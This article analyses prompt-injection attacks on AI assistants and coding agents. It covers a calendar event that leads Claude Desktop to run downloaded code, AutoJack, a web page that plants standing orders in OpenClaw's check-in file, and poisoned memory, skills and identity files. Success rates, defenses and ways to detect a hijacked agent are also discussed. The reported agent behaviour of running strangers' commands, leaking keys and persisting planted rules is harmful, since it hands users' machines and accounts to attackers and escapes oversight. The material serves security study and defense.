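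Current models can tell content from instructions, but not reliably. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the project's threat model, says that the models OpenClaw recommends mostly respect the tags around outside content. It also calls the tags "soft guidance" that an attacker can overcome by repeatedly adjusting the text. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro therefore makes a claim that is a little too strong when he argues, in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, that current models can't make the distinction.

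An attacker can also disguise where the text comes from. According to MITRE, the web page in HiddenLayer's demonstration abused the special markers that structure OpenClaw's input, and the model then called the command tool without telling the user. By May 2026, OpenClaw was removing the markers of several common model families from outside content before the model read it. This makes it harder to pass off a stranger's text as the user's, but an attacker doesn't need to fake the source if the instruction looks like a plausible step in the task.

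Once the model has accepted the instruction, the harness handles the resulting tool request like any other, checking it against whatever rules it has and running the tool if they allow it. The request usually doesn't include which sentence in the context prompted it, so a command the user wanted can look identical to one a stranger wanted. This makes it hard for the harness to refuse an action because of who asked for it, although it can refuse certain types of action altogether.

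The danger often comes from a combination of tools. An assistant that can both read a calendar and run commands can let a stranger run commands through the text of a calendar event. Neither tool is enough alone, because the calendar tool can't install anything and the command tool doesn't bring in a stranger's text.

### A calendar event and Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, Roy Paz and colleagues at LayerX, a browser-security company, demonstrated such a combination in an attack on the desktop version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They describe the attack in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*.

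Claude Desktop Extensions are add-on programs that give Claude more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Users install them with one click from Anthropic's marketplace, much like browser add-ons. Chrome runs its add-ons in a sandbox, but according to LayerX, Claude's extensions ran outside any sandbox, with full privileges on the computer. They could read any file, run commands, access stored passwords and change operating system settings.

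The attack needed two extensions, one that reads Google Calendar and one that runs commands on the computer (LayerX gives Desktop Commander as an example). The researchers added a calendar event whose title suggested routine work. Its description listed two steps, downloading a software project from the internet and running it. They didn't hide the text or use special wording to manipulate the model.

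The user then asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". Claude read the event, treated its two steps as the task, and passed them to the extension that could run commands. That extension downloaded the code and ran it without a confirmation prompt. An attacker who had written the event would then have had their own program running on the user's computer.

LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to be about scheduling conflicts or protecting the user's time. That is probably right for most calendars, but the request was vague and the event supplied the missing detail. A programmer might well write such an event as a reminder to themselves. A careful human assistant would have checked who had created it, and LayerX doesn't report whether Claude had that information.

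CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) describes the calendar event as an invitation, which would be the obvious way for a stranger to add it. LayerX called the attack zero-click, and it fits the broad definition because the user did nothing unusual. However, the reading was incidental rather than automatic, since the user had to ask Claude about the calendar. The user also asked Claude to act on what it found. A request for a summary would have given Claude much less reason to run anything, but LayerX published no comparison of the two requests.

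LayerX wrote that the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. It didn't say how many of these users had both a connector that brought in strangers' text and a tool that could run commands without the user's approval. The number fully exposed was probably smaller, perhaps much smaller. LayerX also called the attack reliable, but didn't say how many times it tried the attack or which version of Claude it used.

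News reports repeated LayerX's own severity score for the finding, 10.0, the maximum on the CVSS scale. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine, in *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, that the score followed versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard. Version 3.0 allows a 10.0 only if user interaction is rated "none". If it were rated "required", the score could be at most 9.6, which is still critical. Whether the finding was a vulnerability at all was a bigger question than its score.

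Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". It described the MCP feature in Claude Desktop as a tool for local development, where users choose which MCP programs to run and give them permissions. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that a victim would need to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The company recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

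This would also explain why LayerX saw no confirmation prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Desktop had a block available, but the user had turned it off. The Decoder gives a different reason for the decision not to issue a fix, which it attributes to the LayerX researchers and not to Anthropic. In that account, a fix would have limited Claude's freedom to combine tools.

### Eight coding agents

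Coding agents usually have both kinds of tool from the start, because programming involves reading a lot of other people's text and running commands. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. The researchers read the agents' source code where they could and recorded the messages between the agents and their models.

Attacks could run arbitrary commands in five of the eight agents. In four, they could also copy out files from anywhere on the developer's computer. The attacks worked with the default settings and without anyone approving an action. The developer did have to start a task, such as retrieving a web page, and the agent again read the hostile text in the course of that task.

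All eight agents had at least one route by which an outsider's text could reach the model. The five probably differed from the other three in their tools and checks, although they may also have used different models. The researchers found 15 security issues in total. Some were loose policies, such as letting an agent read or write files outside the project without asking. Others were programming mistakes in the checks. In two agents, injected text could trigger tools that the developer had switched off.

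By default, six of the eight agents asked for the developer's approval before running commands. Another let a language model decide, and the last ran commands without asking. Five agents ran the attackers' commands, so at least three of them must have been agents that normally asked. An approval prompt therefore doesn't stop an attack if injected text can get around it.

Lee and colleagues withheld the agents' names because they were still reporting the problems to the companies. They also didn't report how often each attack worked. The results show that attacks could succeed on most of these products in 2025, but not how likely a successful attack was or whether the products are still vulnerable.

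### AutoJack: a web page and three ordinary flaws

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack it called AutoJack, which barely required the model to accept anything. The company's researchers found it in AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping AI agents with a framework from Microsoft Research.

In the researchers' test, a developer ran AutoGen Studio on the same computer as an agent that summarized web pages. The user gave the agent the address of the attacker's page, and the agent opened the page in its own browser. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio and had it start a program. They chose the Windows calculator, which appeared within seconds, but an attacker could have chosen any program the developer's account could run.

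The attack combined three ordinary software flaws:

- AutoGen Studio trusted connections that appeared to come from the same computer. This is a reasonable defense against a hostile page in the developer's normal browser, but Microsoft found that a page in the agent's browser could pass the check.
- The part of AutoGen Studio that received these connections required no login, even if the developer had turned logins on for the rest of the program.
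- AutoGen Studio started whatever program the connection specified, without checking that it was a tool server.

The model only opened a page, as the user had asked. Even a model that never followed a stranger's instructions could have done that. An attacker might use an injection earlier to steer an agent towards the page, but this test worked without one. Most people would consider a browser a fairly harmless tool. The harmful capability belonged to another program on the same computer, and the flaws removed the blocks that should have protected that program.

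The maintainers fixed the flaws during development, and the vulnerable feature never appeared in a release of the installable package. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source code during a certain period were exposed.

Microsoft calls the agent a "confused deputy", a security term for a program whose authority an outsider misuses. It also warns more broadly about developer tools that trust any connection from the same computer. That trust was more reasonable when everything on the computer acted for its owner, but an agent that browses the web may load a page that acts for someone else.

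In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. The attack used a malicious browser extension rather than a hostile page. An extension that could control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on the computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. Like the attacker's Telegram messages in Zenity Labs' demonstration, these orders came through a channel that the assistant normally obeys. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design.

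### Whether injected text alone is a vulnerability

AutoJack was easy to classify because it depended on programming errors that the maintainers could correct. LayerX's finding involved no such error. CSO Online reported that analysts, security leaders and even Anthropic didn't dispute the facts. They disagreed about whether AI companies should make their products secure or customers' security chiefs should adjust the settings.

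Two attacks that both run a stranger's program on the user's computer can get different responses from OpenClaw's developers, depending on how the attacks are classified. OpenClaw's security program page sets a target of seven days for fixing critical vulnerabilities, including remote code execution. But under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the developers close a report without action if the attack consists only of prompt injection and gets past no barrier such as a sandbox.

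### The case for user responsibility

OpenClaw's rule has a sensible basis. The developers tell users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit what it can do if that happens. On this view, the developers learn nothing new from a report that someone has manipulated the model, but they do learn something if a manipulated model got out of its sandbox, because the sandbox should have held. The rule also gives them a clear test, which they need because they receive many AI-generated reports of theoretical problems.

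Anthropic's answer is based more on consent. The user installed a tool that can run any command and let it do so without asking, so the tool stays within its permissions even when it runs a harmful command. The company could reasonably add that many programmers want this, since an agent that asks before every command is much less useful.

But the comparison with third-party software is limited, because caution about new software mostly means checking who made it and whether it is malicious. In LayerX's attack, the calendar extension, the command tool and Claude could all have come from honest developers. The malicious party was whoever wrote the calendar event, and the user couldn't have checked for that when installing the software.

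It is also unclear what the user consented to. Someone who lets a command tool run without approval prompts may be thinking only of commands they will request themselves, and not agreeing to run commands from anyone who can send them a calendar invitation. The problem gets worse with more extensions. A person with ten has made ten decisions about permissions, but text from one extension could influence the use of another in 90 ways.

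The consent argument is weaker still for OpenClaw. Anthropic says LayerX's scenario requires a user who has turned off the approval prompts. OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, so a user who never looked at the settings hasn't chosen this. The developers call the default "intentional UX" (user experience).

The documentation might have misled users who did look for information. According to the page about the security program, OpenClaw by default refuses commands that aren't on a list of permitted ones and asks the user for approval. A diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels the sandbox as the default, but the May security guide describes it as opt-in. The developers may not have updated these passages. Still, users can hardly accept a risk knowingly if the documentation presents protections as defaults when they are off by default.

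### The case for product responsibility

LayerX argues that calendar data should never go automatically to a tool that runs commands unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Anthropic is in the best position to build this rule into Claude Desktop, because the makers of individual extensions don't know what else a customer has installed, and Claude chooses which extensions to combine.

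Lee and colleagues got a similar response from makers of coding agents. Some companies called certain findings intended behavior and wouldn't fix them, largely because the user had to start the attack. The researchers replied that the user only had to do ordinary things, such as search the web or copy a code repository. They have the better argument, because a coding agent that is safe only if its user avoids web pages isn't safe for ordinary programming.

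OpenClaw's developers give direct prompt injection, in which the attacker messages the assistant, the highest risk rating in their threat model. They also list a path from injection to running commands among the most critical. In that path the attacker has to get around command approval, which the default settings don't require. These ratings don't contradict the exclusion, since a problem can be a serious risk without being a programming error, but they make it hard to treat the problem as the user's alone.

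The guard on OpenClaw's settings is a better test of the rule. The gap that the developers closed in version 2026.4.20 is now listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as *CVE-2026-45001* (Rapid7). GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes another gap. The developers had maintained the list of protected settings by hand and hadn't kept it up to date as they added new settings, so a manipulated model could permanently change settings that affected how OpenClaw ran commands, connected to the network and passed on login details.

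The developers rated this gap as high severity. In version 2026.4.23 they reversed the guard so that it refuses every change except those on a short list. They explained that OpenClaw doesn't treat the model as trusted, and that the guard was an explicit boundary between the model and the person in charge.

So an injection that changed a protected setting counted as a serious vulnerability, while one that ran a program and stole the user's files could count as expected behavior, even though it might easily do more harm. The classification depended on whether the attack crossed a barrier the developers had set up, which means a product with fewer safeguards can have fewer recognized vulnerabilities.

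Making the product responsible is also difficult because a good fix isn't obvious. LayerX's consent rule would be only a small inconvenience if it applied just to calendars. But strangers' text also arrives in emails, documents and web pages, and users sometimes want Claude to run commands based on it, as when a programmer asks it to follow the installation instructions on a website. If Claude asked for consent every time, many people would probably stop reading the prompts.

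Companies therefore can't reasonably promise to prevent every injection. They can choose safer defaults, describe them accurately and warn users about risky combinations of tools. Microsoft advises developers who build on AutoGen to assume that an attacker controls any tool setting the model's output can influence. This advice also leaves much of the work to the maker of the product.

Paz, who rated the LayerX finding 10.0, doesn't place all the responsibility on the AI companies either. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures which part of an AI tool. OpenClaw's definition helps sort reports, but it doesn't settle that question. The answer may differ between products, because Anthropic can point to a prompt that the user turned off, while a typical OpenClaw user never had one.

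## How a single injected action becomes lasting control

When a session ends, an instruction that the assistant picked up from a web page leaves its context, and the attacker has to get the assistant to read it again. To keep control, the attacker needs to change the assistant's persistent state, which is the settings, instruction files, memory and add-ons that it reloads in later sessions. Personal assistants rely on this state, so they offer plenty of targets.

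### What the assistant reloads

OpenClaw keeps much of its persistent state as ordinary text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes most of the items in this table.

| Item | What it holds | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and limits | Every session |
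| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the user |
| Daily notes | A log for each day | Usually today's and yesterday's at the start of a session, older ones on demand |
| Skills | Add-ons with instructions and sometimes scripts | Descriptions every session, the rest when a task needs it |
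| Check-in list | Standing tasks for the assistant to do on a timer | Every scheduled check-in |

In early 2026 the check-in list was a workspace file called HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the assistant reads it every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login. Coding agents have similar files. Claude Code loads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex loads AGENTS.md.

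### The assistant can edit its own instructions

A newly installed assistant has no information about its owner and adapts to them by taking notes. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default rules file, tells the assistant to edit its long-term memory freely and to update the rules file or the relevant skill when it learns a lesson. The model therefore writes text in one session that it will read as guidance in the next.

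Suppose a user mentions that they have a new accountant. The assistant saves the accountant's address, and a month later it sends the invoices there without having to ask. An email from a stranger announcing a new accountant could lead the assistant to do the same.

The template also suggests a scheduled job that goes through the daily notes every few days and moves lasting preferences into the user profile. It tells the assistant to write these as direct instructions without dates, partly because the profile is limited to 4,000 characters. A claim from an email could therefore end up in the profile as an undated command. The daily notes might still have the history, but someone would have to check them.

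McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer compare this design with "write xor execute", a security rule that operating systems apply to a computer's memory. A region of memory may be writable or executable but not both at once, so an attacker who writes data into memory can't simply run it as a program. OpenClaw's instruction files break the rule because the model can write to them and the harness later puts their contents into the system prompt. The researchers recommend a separation that the assistant can't bypass, with the user approving any change to the skills, tools or system prompt.

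The comparison is imperfect because a processor runs whatever code it is given, while a model may ignore a strange line in SOUL.md. The rule is also much easier to apply to some files than to others. Few users need their assistant to rewrite its operating rules, but an assistant that can't write to its memory can't learn their preferences. Since a preference is a kind of instruction, there is no clean way to store it as data that never affects behavior.

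### A web page that changed the check-in list

McCauley and colleagues showed in February 2026 how an attacker could use this loop. A user asked OpenClaw to summarize a web page, and hidden text on the page led the model to download and run a script. The script already let the researchers run anything they liked on the computer, but they used it to add a few lines to the check-in list, instructing the assistant to visit their server, look for tasks there and carry them out.

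The assistant then checked for new instructions every 30 minutes. The researchers used these instructions to make it send them the user's keys and access tokens for other services, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted. Starting a new chat didn't stop the attack, because the harness also included the check-in list in the system prompt of each new session.

Zenity Labs had used a Windows scheduled task to keep its access, whereas HiddenLayer used a timer built into OpenClaw. HiddenLayer's attack persisted as a few lines of text in a file that the assistant was supposed to read. OpenClaw's standard check-in prompt included an instruction to follow that file "strictly", and by default the harness didn't send the results of a check-in to any chat app.

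The script changed the file directly, so a rule requiring the model to ask before editing its own files might not have applied. Stopping the script would have required a limit outside the model, such as a sandbox or enforced write protection.

In a smaller test, the researchers used an injection to alter the assistant's memories, and the assistant then wrote in capital letters in every chat. They reported no success rate for either attack. OpenClaw's newer documentation no longer lists HEARTBEAT.md among the standard files. Each scheduled job now has its own notes, but the assistant can update those too, so the loop still exists.

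### Twelve kinds of harm on a live assistant

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues measured how often poisoned state leads to harm in their live copy of OpenClaw, which was connected to Gmail and Stripe. Six of the 12 harmful outcomes they chose leaked private data, such as a scan of the owner's passport, and the other six were hard to undo, such as permanently deleting emails or refunding recent customers. Stripe ran in test mode, and the researchers owned every address that received mail.

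In most attacks, the researchers planted false text or a harmful add-on in one session, then sent a request that would activate it in a second. In one case, they planted a false memory that the owner regularly issued refunds. When they later requested the usual refunds, the assistant refunded a batch of payments without checking. Without the false memory, it had asked for confirmation.

The researchers separately poisoned memory, skills and identity files, which cover the persona, user profile and operating rules. They tested each model on 88 cases, running each case five times. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action without asking, so a request for clarification counted as a defense. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

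| What was poisoned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Memory | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 44.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity files | 85.4 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Skills | 88.5 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 68.3 |

Poisoning made every model much less safe, including Opus 4.6, the most resistant. Even without poisoning, the assistant took the harmful action in about a quarter of cases, just because of how the request was worded. Poisoning therefore added roughly 40 to 50 percentage points on average.

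The attacks in the skills row succeeded far more often through scripts than through text. When the harmful instruction was in a skill's written description, Opus 4.6 followed it in only 3.3% of cases. When it was in a script that came with the skill, the attack worked every time, because the model ran the script without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused, which lowered the attack's success rate to 77.1%. A better model therefore helps against harmful text but may not help against harmful code. The tests assumed that the user had installed the skill, so these attacks weren't zero-click.

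The memory and identity attacks weren't zero-click either. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, the channel the owner used to give orders. The models accepted 87.5% to 100% of the memory injections, which isn't surprising, because an assistant is supposed to remember what its owner asks it to. An attacker who can only send a document or an email lacks such a channel. Zenity Labs' attackers had one only after they added their own Telegram connection.

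The attacks also needed a suitable request later. A planted refund habit does nothing until someone asks for refunds, and the success rates don't account for the chance that no one does. HiddenLayer's attack didn't need such a request, because the check-in itself activated the planted text.

### Multiplying the two stages

The chance that a two-stage attack works should be the chance that the assistant accepts the injection, multiplied by the chance that it then takes the harmful action:

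P(success) = P(injection) × P(trigger given injection)

Wang and colleagues report that, with Opus 4.6 and the identity files, the assistant accepted 65.4% of injections and acted on the planted text in 60.8% of cases. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives about 40%, but the full attack succeeded in 33.1% of cases. The table makes the same comparison for all four models, in percent.

| Model | Injection accepted | Harmful action with text in place | Product | Measured |
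|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 39.8 | 33.1 |

The formula is sound as long as harm only follows an accepted injection. But the 60.8% isn't quite the second term, because it comes from separate tests in which the researchers planted the text in the files themselves, so every case started with a successful injection. In the full attack, the text was there only if the assistant had agreed to write it. Dividing 33.1 by 65.4 suggests that the assistant acted on about 51% of the injections it had accepted, rather than 61%.

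One possible reason is that an assistant may shorten a request or add a caveat when saving it, which could make the saved version less effective than the researchers' own.

The injections that the assistant accepted most often may also have been the ones it acted on least often, in which case multiplying the two average rates would overstate how often attacks succeed. Suppose the assistant always accepts one attack but then acts on it only 20% of the time, and accepts a second attack 30% of the time but then always acts on it. The average acceptance rate is 65% and the average action rate is 60%, which gives a product of 39%. The attacks actually succeed 20% and 30% of the time, an average of 25%. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the two rates are uncorrelated across attacks.

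Chance probably plays a part as well. Each figure comes from 26 cases run five times, and the results for Opus 4.6 varied by about three to five points between runs. For Sonnet 4.5, the product is slightly below the measured rate, which neither of the other explanations would predict. GPT-5.4 accepted every injection into the long-term memory file, so there was no selection. Yet it acted on 85% of the texts the researchers had put in place and about 78% of those it had saved itself, a figure calculated from the published averages. That gap must come from wording or chance, but the data don't show which.

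Multiplying the probabilities is still useful for rough estimates. If an assistant accepted 10% of the instructions in strangers' emails and acted on 60% of those it accepted, the attack would work 6% of the time.

Planted text that persists has another chance to work in every session that loads it. If it had a 10% chance each time and the attempts were independent, the probability of it working at least once in 20 sessions would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignored a line yesterday will often ignore it today, but a half-hourly check-in gives an attacker 48 attempts a day.

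### Whether a stranger's text can get into memory

Newer studies disagree about how easily outside content gets into an assistant's files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in a fictional software engineer's workspace. In early trials, they struggled to get the agents to overwrite their own files using outside content, even though the workspace rules required the agents to save anything useful without asking. They suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged, but they didn't publish a success rate for these trials. Their main tests began with the harmful text already in place, as could happen if a user copied a set of rules from a public forum.

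By contrast, the emails that Zhang and colleagues used to plant false memories in OpenClaw also worked on Claude Code's developer kit, in 71.4% of cases with Sonnet 4.6.

In *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also controlled only outside content, such as emails, forum posts and marketplace listings. The content looked like a routine update worth remembering. In one scenario, it led the assistant to adopt a rule about copying an extra address on emails. Across four scenarios and four models, 372 of 480 attacks (78%) on an unprotected OpenClaw changed what the assistant did in a later session. This rate is about as high as those Wang and colleagues got with the owner's chat channel.

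*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found a lower average of about 50% across two agents, and *MemoryDojo* (2026) found large differences between memory systems.

The difference between *Bad Memory* and the other studies may be due to effort. Gadgil and colleagues describe their attempts only as an initial exploration, while Zhang and colleagues built their attack for this purpose. The content may also matter. Memory is meant to store facts such as where to send mail, and a model has less reason to refuse a plausible one than an order to rewrite its rules. It therefore seems likely that strangers can often plant false facts in an assistant like OpenClaw, but much less certain that they can rewrite a coding agent's operating rules. The attacks in *ZoneClaw* misdirected messages or sent the assistant to the wrong source of information, but none gave the attacker control of the computer.

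### What happens to the text once it is in place

Gadgil and colleagues planted three instructions separately and tested each model ten times on each. One instruction was to make new programs read and print the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Haiku 4.5 did this in eight trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while the stronger Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did.

A less obvious instruction, to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws, worked better on strong models. Opus 4.7 installed it in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. The last instruction was to recommend a particular credit card, which GPT-5.5 always did and Opus 4.7 never did. The researchers put each instruction in a different file, so it is hard to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of its location.

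Models that refused a planted instruction didn't necessarily remove it. When the researchers ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 had the lowest average attack success rate in the tests that combined different attacks, but the planted text was still there at the end of 93% of those sequences. With the credit card rule, it typically pointed out the suspicious lines and offered to delete them, but left the decision to the user. This is reasonable, since an assistant that deletes its owner's rules whenever they look odd would cause other problems. But if the user doesn't respond, the text is still there when they later switch to a cheaper model.

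GPT-5.2 scored a perfect 0% on the package instruction because it never ran the installation, but it did something worse by copying the requirement into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

An agent's own work can also act as a kind of memory. In one set of trials, Haiku 4.5 added the key-reading code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The researchers attribute the increase to the later sessions finding the code in an existing program and treating it as normal practice.

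Users may not notice any of this. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, a planted rule changed the payee in an otherwise complete expense summary. Once an agent had saved a rule from outside content, the rule redirected 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of tasks on average, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the job and showed nothing unusual in its work. The initial task had asked the agent to adopt a convention, so these results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker can get a rule saved.

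The planted rules also lost their effect slowly. In a separate test on Claude Code, GPT-5 followed saved rules in 70% of cases in the next session and in 60% after four unrelated sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%.

### Protecting the files without freezing them

*Your Agent, Their Asset* tests several defenses, mostly on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable of its four models. Adding safety facts to the agent's memory, such as a note that refunds are irreversible, cut the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. Adding general safety principles to the agent's operating rules cut it only to 55%.

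A checklist that the assistant went through before risky actions worked best. One item was whether the owner had clearly requested the action or the assistant had inferred the request from its notes. Attack success rates fell to 17.5% for memory attacks and 9.2% for identity attacks. Attacks through skills still worked 63.8% of the time because scripts run without going through the checklist. The assistant had to load the checklist at the start of each session; when the researchers only installed it, memory attacks still succeeded 71.7% of the time.

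They also tested what they called file protection on all four models. It reduced the success rate of malicious edits to memory and identity files from 87% to 5%. But it also reduced the success rate of legitimate edits, such as saving a contact's details, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues concluded that there is a basic trade-off between an assistant's ability to learn and its safety.

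This conclusion may be too strong. The protection was a written instruction to show the user any lasting change and wait for approval. The test counted an edit only if the file changed, so many of the legitimate edits were probably waiting for an answer. With a real user, the assistant might still learn, but ask for approval several times a day. That would still be a burden, and users who approve everything would let the malicious edits through too. The 5% is also not guaranteed, because nothing enforced the instruction, and it was stored in AGENTS.md, one of the files it was meant to protect.

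Ma and colleagues got a much better result by changing how the memory works. Their version of OpenClaw saves claims from outside content in a low-trust zone, with their sources. The parts of the assistant that plan and carry out tasks can't read that zone. A gatekeeper component moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against what is already there and the owner's fixed policy. The part that reads outside content can't take outward actions.

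With this design, successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the assistant still did its job in 458 of the 480 trials. It also kept learning from harmless emails; in 30 trials, the gatekeeper approved all three useful facts every time. The attackers' claims usually stayed in the low-trust zone, where the assistant could remember them without letting them affect later tasks.

These results come from the designers of the defense, who tested only two strategies for attackers who knew how it worked, with 15 trials each. The prototype separates the zones through prompts and tool settings, and the operating system doesn't enforce the boundaries, so a script like HiddenLayer's, running with the user's full rights, could probably still write to the trusted zone directly.

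## Detecting a hijacked assistant and removing the attacker

An attacker who has hijacked an assistant can control the computer by sending the assistant orders, either over a chat channel or by planting an instruction to check a server for them. The attacker can also have the assistant install a separate program that takes orders directly from the attacker. Zenity Labs did both in one attack. Defenders have to check for both, because removing one can leave the other in place.

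| | Orders to the assistant | Separate program |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can reach | Files and commands open to the assistant, plus connected accounts such as email | Whatever the user's account can reach on the computer, including stored passwords and tokens |
| What can get in the way | The model may misunderstand or refuse | Security software may block the program |
| What survives a restart | Changed settings, instruction files and scheduled jobs, which take effect when the assistant starts again | The program, if the attacker set it to start automatically |
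| What survives removal of the assistant | Stolen credentials and any tasks created in the operating system | The program and anything it has stolen |
| What a defender can see | An approved assistant that runs commands and contacts chat and model services | An unfamiliar program, often connected to an unfamiliar server |

If OpenClaw runs outside a sandbox, an attacker who controls the assistant can reach much the same things as one who installs a separate remote-control program, because the assistant can run any command its user can. The separate program is more dependable for the attacker because it also works when the assistant is off. Zenity Labs reported that the changes it made to the assistant would survive a restart, but didn't say whether its remote-control program would.

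### Why security software can miss orders to the assistant

Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records programs, file changes and network connections on each device and looks for suspicious patterns. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for AI agents at Uber. The paper explains that EDR can record that an agent wrote a file, but not the user's request or the reasoning that led to it. Saving a settings file for the user can therefore look the same as saving one for an attacker.

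A hijacked assistant can be hard to detect because the user installed it and its commands run under the user's own account. Six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an attacker who misuses a trusted agent can leave logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. Network traffic may not reveal the attack either, since connections to Telegram or a model provider are normal for an assistant.

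Zenity Labs wrote that its new chat channel triggered no alerts, but without details of the workstation's security software, this is weak evidence that such a channel is hard to detect. A company that doesn't use Telegram could treat any connection to it as a warning sign. When the assistant fetches commands from the attacker's own server, as in HiddenLayer's attack, defenders can look for connections to an unfamiliar address.

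Some companies don't know they have an assistant to monitor. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, employees can install OpenClaw without administrator rights, and it has no distinctive network signature. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) includes searches for processes with OpenClaw's current or former names, which would miss a renamed copy or a different assistant. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a Windows tool that combines several weak signs, such as running processes, recent address lookups and files on disk. The tool is designed to find even a short homemade script that calls a model, but finding an assistant doesn't show who controls it.

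### Traces of a hijacked assistant

OpenClaw keeps detailed records. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed a February version on a Linux virtual machine, saved a disk image after each action, and compared consecutive images to see which files each action changed. Their findings and Microsoft's advice suggest where to look.

| Sign | Where to look | Why it may be misleading or missing |
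|---|---|---|
| New chat connection or approved sender | Settings, their automatic backups and the list of approved senders | The user may have added it |
| Edited instruction file | The file's modification time, and the session transcript | A script can edit the file without the assistant's file tools |
| New scheduled task | OpenClaw's job list and run history, and the operating system's own task list | Assistants create jobs for ordinary reminders |
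| Unusual child process (a program that the assistant starts) | EDR records | OpenClaw often starts other programs in normal use |
| Risky tool call soon after the assistant reads outside content | The session transcript | The user may have asked for the action |

The settings backups are dated, so an investigator can often estimate when a Telegram connection appeared. Changes to instruction files are harder to trace. If the model edits SOUL.md with its file tools, the transcript contains the change. But HiddenLayer's script and Zenity Labs' Windows task edited such files directly, and in those cases the transcript might show only the command that started the script or created the task.

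The same action can also leave different traces. Gruber and Hilgert found that a request for a reminder could produce either a scheduled job or a new line in the check-in list, so investigators have to check both places.

Microsoft advises defenders to look for command shells and download tools that the assistant starts, and to prioritize those that access stored credentials, install packages or contact unusual destinations. It also recommends checking for rarely installed skills, new services that accept network connections and new apps with extensive access to online accounts.

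The order of events in the transcript may be the most useful clue. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a work ticket, and the agent then reads the keys for logging in to other computers and contacts a website. Each action could be legitimate, but together they don't fit the request. Their system looks for such mismatches in the records of three coding tools. It detected 67% of 42 attacks in the team's own test and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks.

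That result is less reassuring at Uber's scale. With no false alarms in 260 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Uber handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so that rate would mean over 100 false alarms daily, though the real number may be much lower. The system also collects its records only once an hour, which gives an attacker time to act before an analyst is alerted.

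*AgentTracer* (2026) works backwards from a harmful action to the injection that caused it. On 300 logs from each of two test sets, it detected 97% of injections on average and identified the entry point with 94% accuracy. Some errors arose because agents also stray from a user's request without any attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that checking finished sessions can identify a hijacking but can't prevent the resulting actions. The paper's tests assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector.

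Gruber and Hilgert suggest detecting an attacker's changes to the records by comparing the transcript with OpenClaw's separate runtime logs. A tool call that appears only in the logs may mean someone edited the transcript. But the version they studied deleted logs older than 24 hours whenever it started. The national agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs, which would make both records more trustworthy.

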